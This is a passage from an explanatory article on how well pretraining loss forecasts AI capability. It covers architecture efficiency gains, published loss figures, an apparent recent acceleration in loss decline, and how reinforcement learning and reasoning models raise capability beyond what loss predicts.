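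Modern recurrent models have constant or slowly changing multipliers, which means that automated researchers could screen architectures in small experiments. But the gains found so far are around twofold, and a thousandfold improvement would require about ten successive gains of that size, with no overlap between them. Tests by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that gains do overlap. When they reverted four Transformer components one at a time, the results implied a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but reverting all four together showed a gain of only 1.33-fold.

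### From loss to capability

Held-out loss is only a proxy for what users care about, which is what a model can do, but it has been a durable one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a common measure of progress for all developers. He published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

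Pretraining loss has recently started to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

Steady growth in compute doesn't easily explain the second rate. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the exponent is 0.093, loss would fall by at most about 0.11 a year from a level near 0.9, even if all of that loss were reducible. Compute must have grown faster, efficiency improved, or the exponent on this data must be larger. The test data come from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more or better code could also have contributed. The published losses aren't enough to separate these causes.

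Large amounts of compute don't seem to be the main reason for Anthropic's recent progress. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. There, a model practices tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The figures below are from his essay, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Higher scores on Anthropic's capability index are better.

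| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss 0.028 lower, as expected from a forecast based on loss. But o3 beats GPT-4o by 22 points at almost the same loss, and beats GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet's score also rose at nearly equal loss, from 130 to 140 points across three versions (3.5 to 3.7).

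Loss is a more reliable way to rank models when they have had similar training after pretraining. Comparing models from different companies is harder because each company measures loss on its own code. Only the slopes of loss against compute are comparable, and a developer can change even those by changing the mix of training data.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A forecast that used only pretraining loss and the older link between loss and capability would have missed more than half of the recent growth in capability. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of capability and finds strong evidence that three have accelerated, driven by reasoning models.

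Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models made a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, more than four times as long as an increase matching the hybrid's 1.7-fold advantage. However, reasoning models use more compute per answer because they generate much more text.

Nobody has measured how this multiplier changes with pretraining compute. Tillman thinks it probably grows, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes, and a weak model rarely succeeds. If he is right, a lower pretraining loss makes the model more capable immediately and also gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward. A one-time gain from a better architecture could then increase capability by more than its compute multiplier suggests.

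The forecast also depends on which capability matters. Olmo Hybrid saved more tokens in reaching a given MMLU score than in reaching a given loss, and a recurrent model can match a Transformer's loss but fail to retrieve details from a document. So forecasters need to fit the relation between loss and benchmark scores separately for each architecture, and again after reinforcement learning.

Generation efficiency may matter more for these forecasts than small differences in loss. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many long attempts, and recurrent layers do this more efficiently than attention layers. At equal loss, a recurrent model or a hybrid could therefore train on more attempts with the same compute budget, an advantage that pretraining exponents don't measure.
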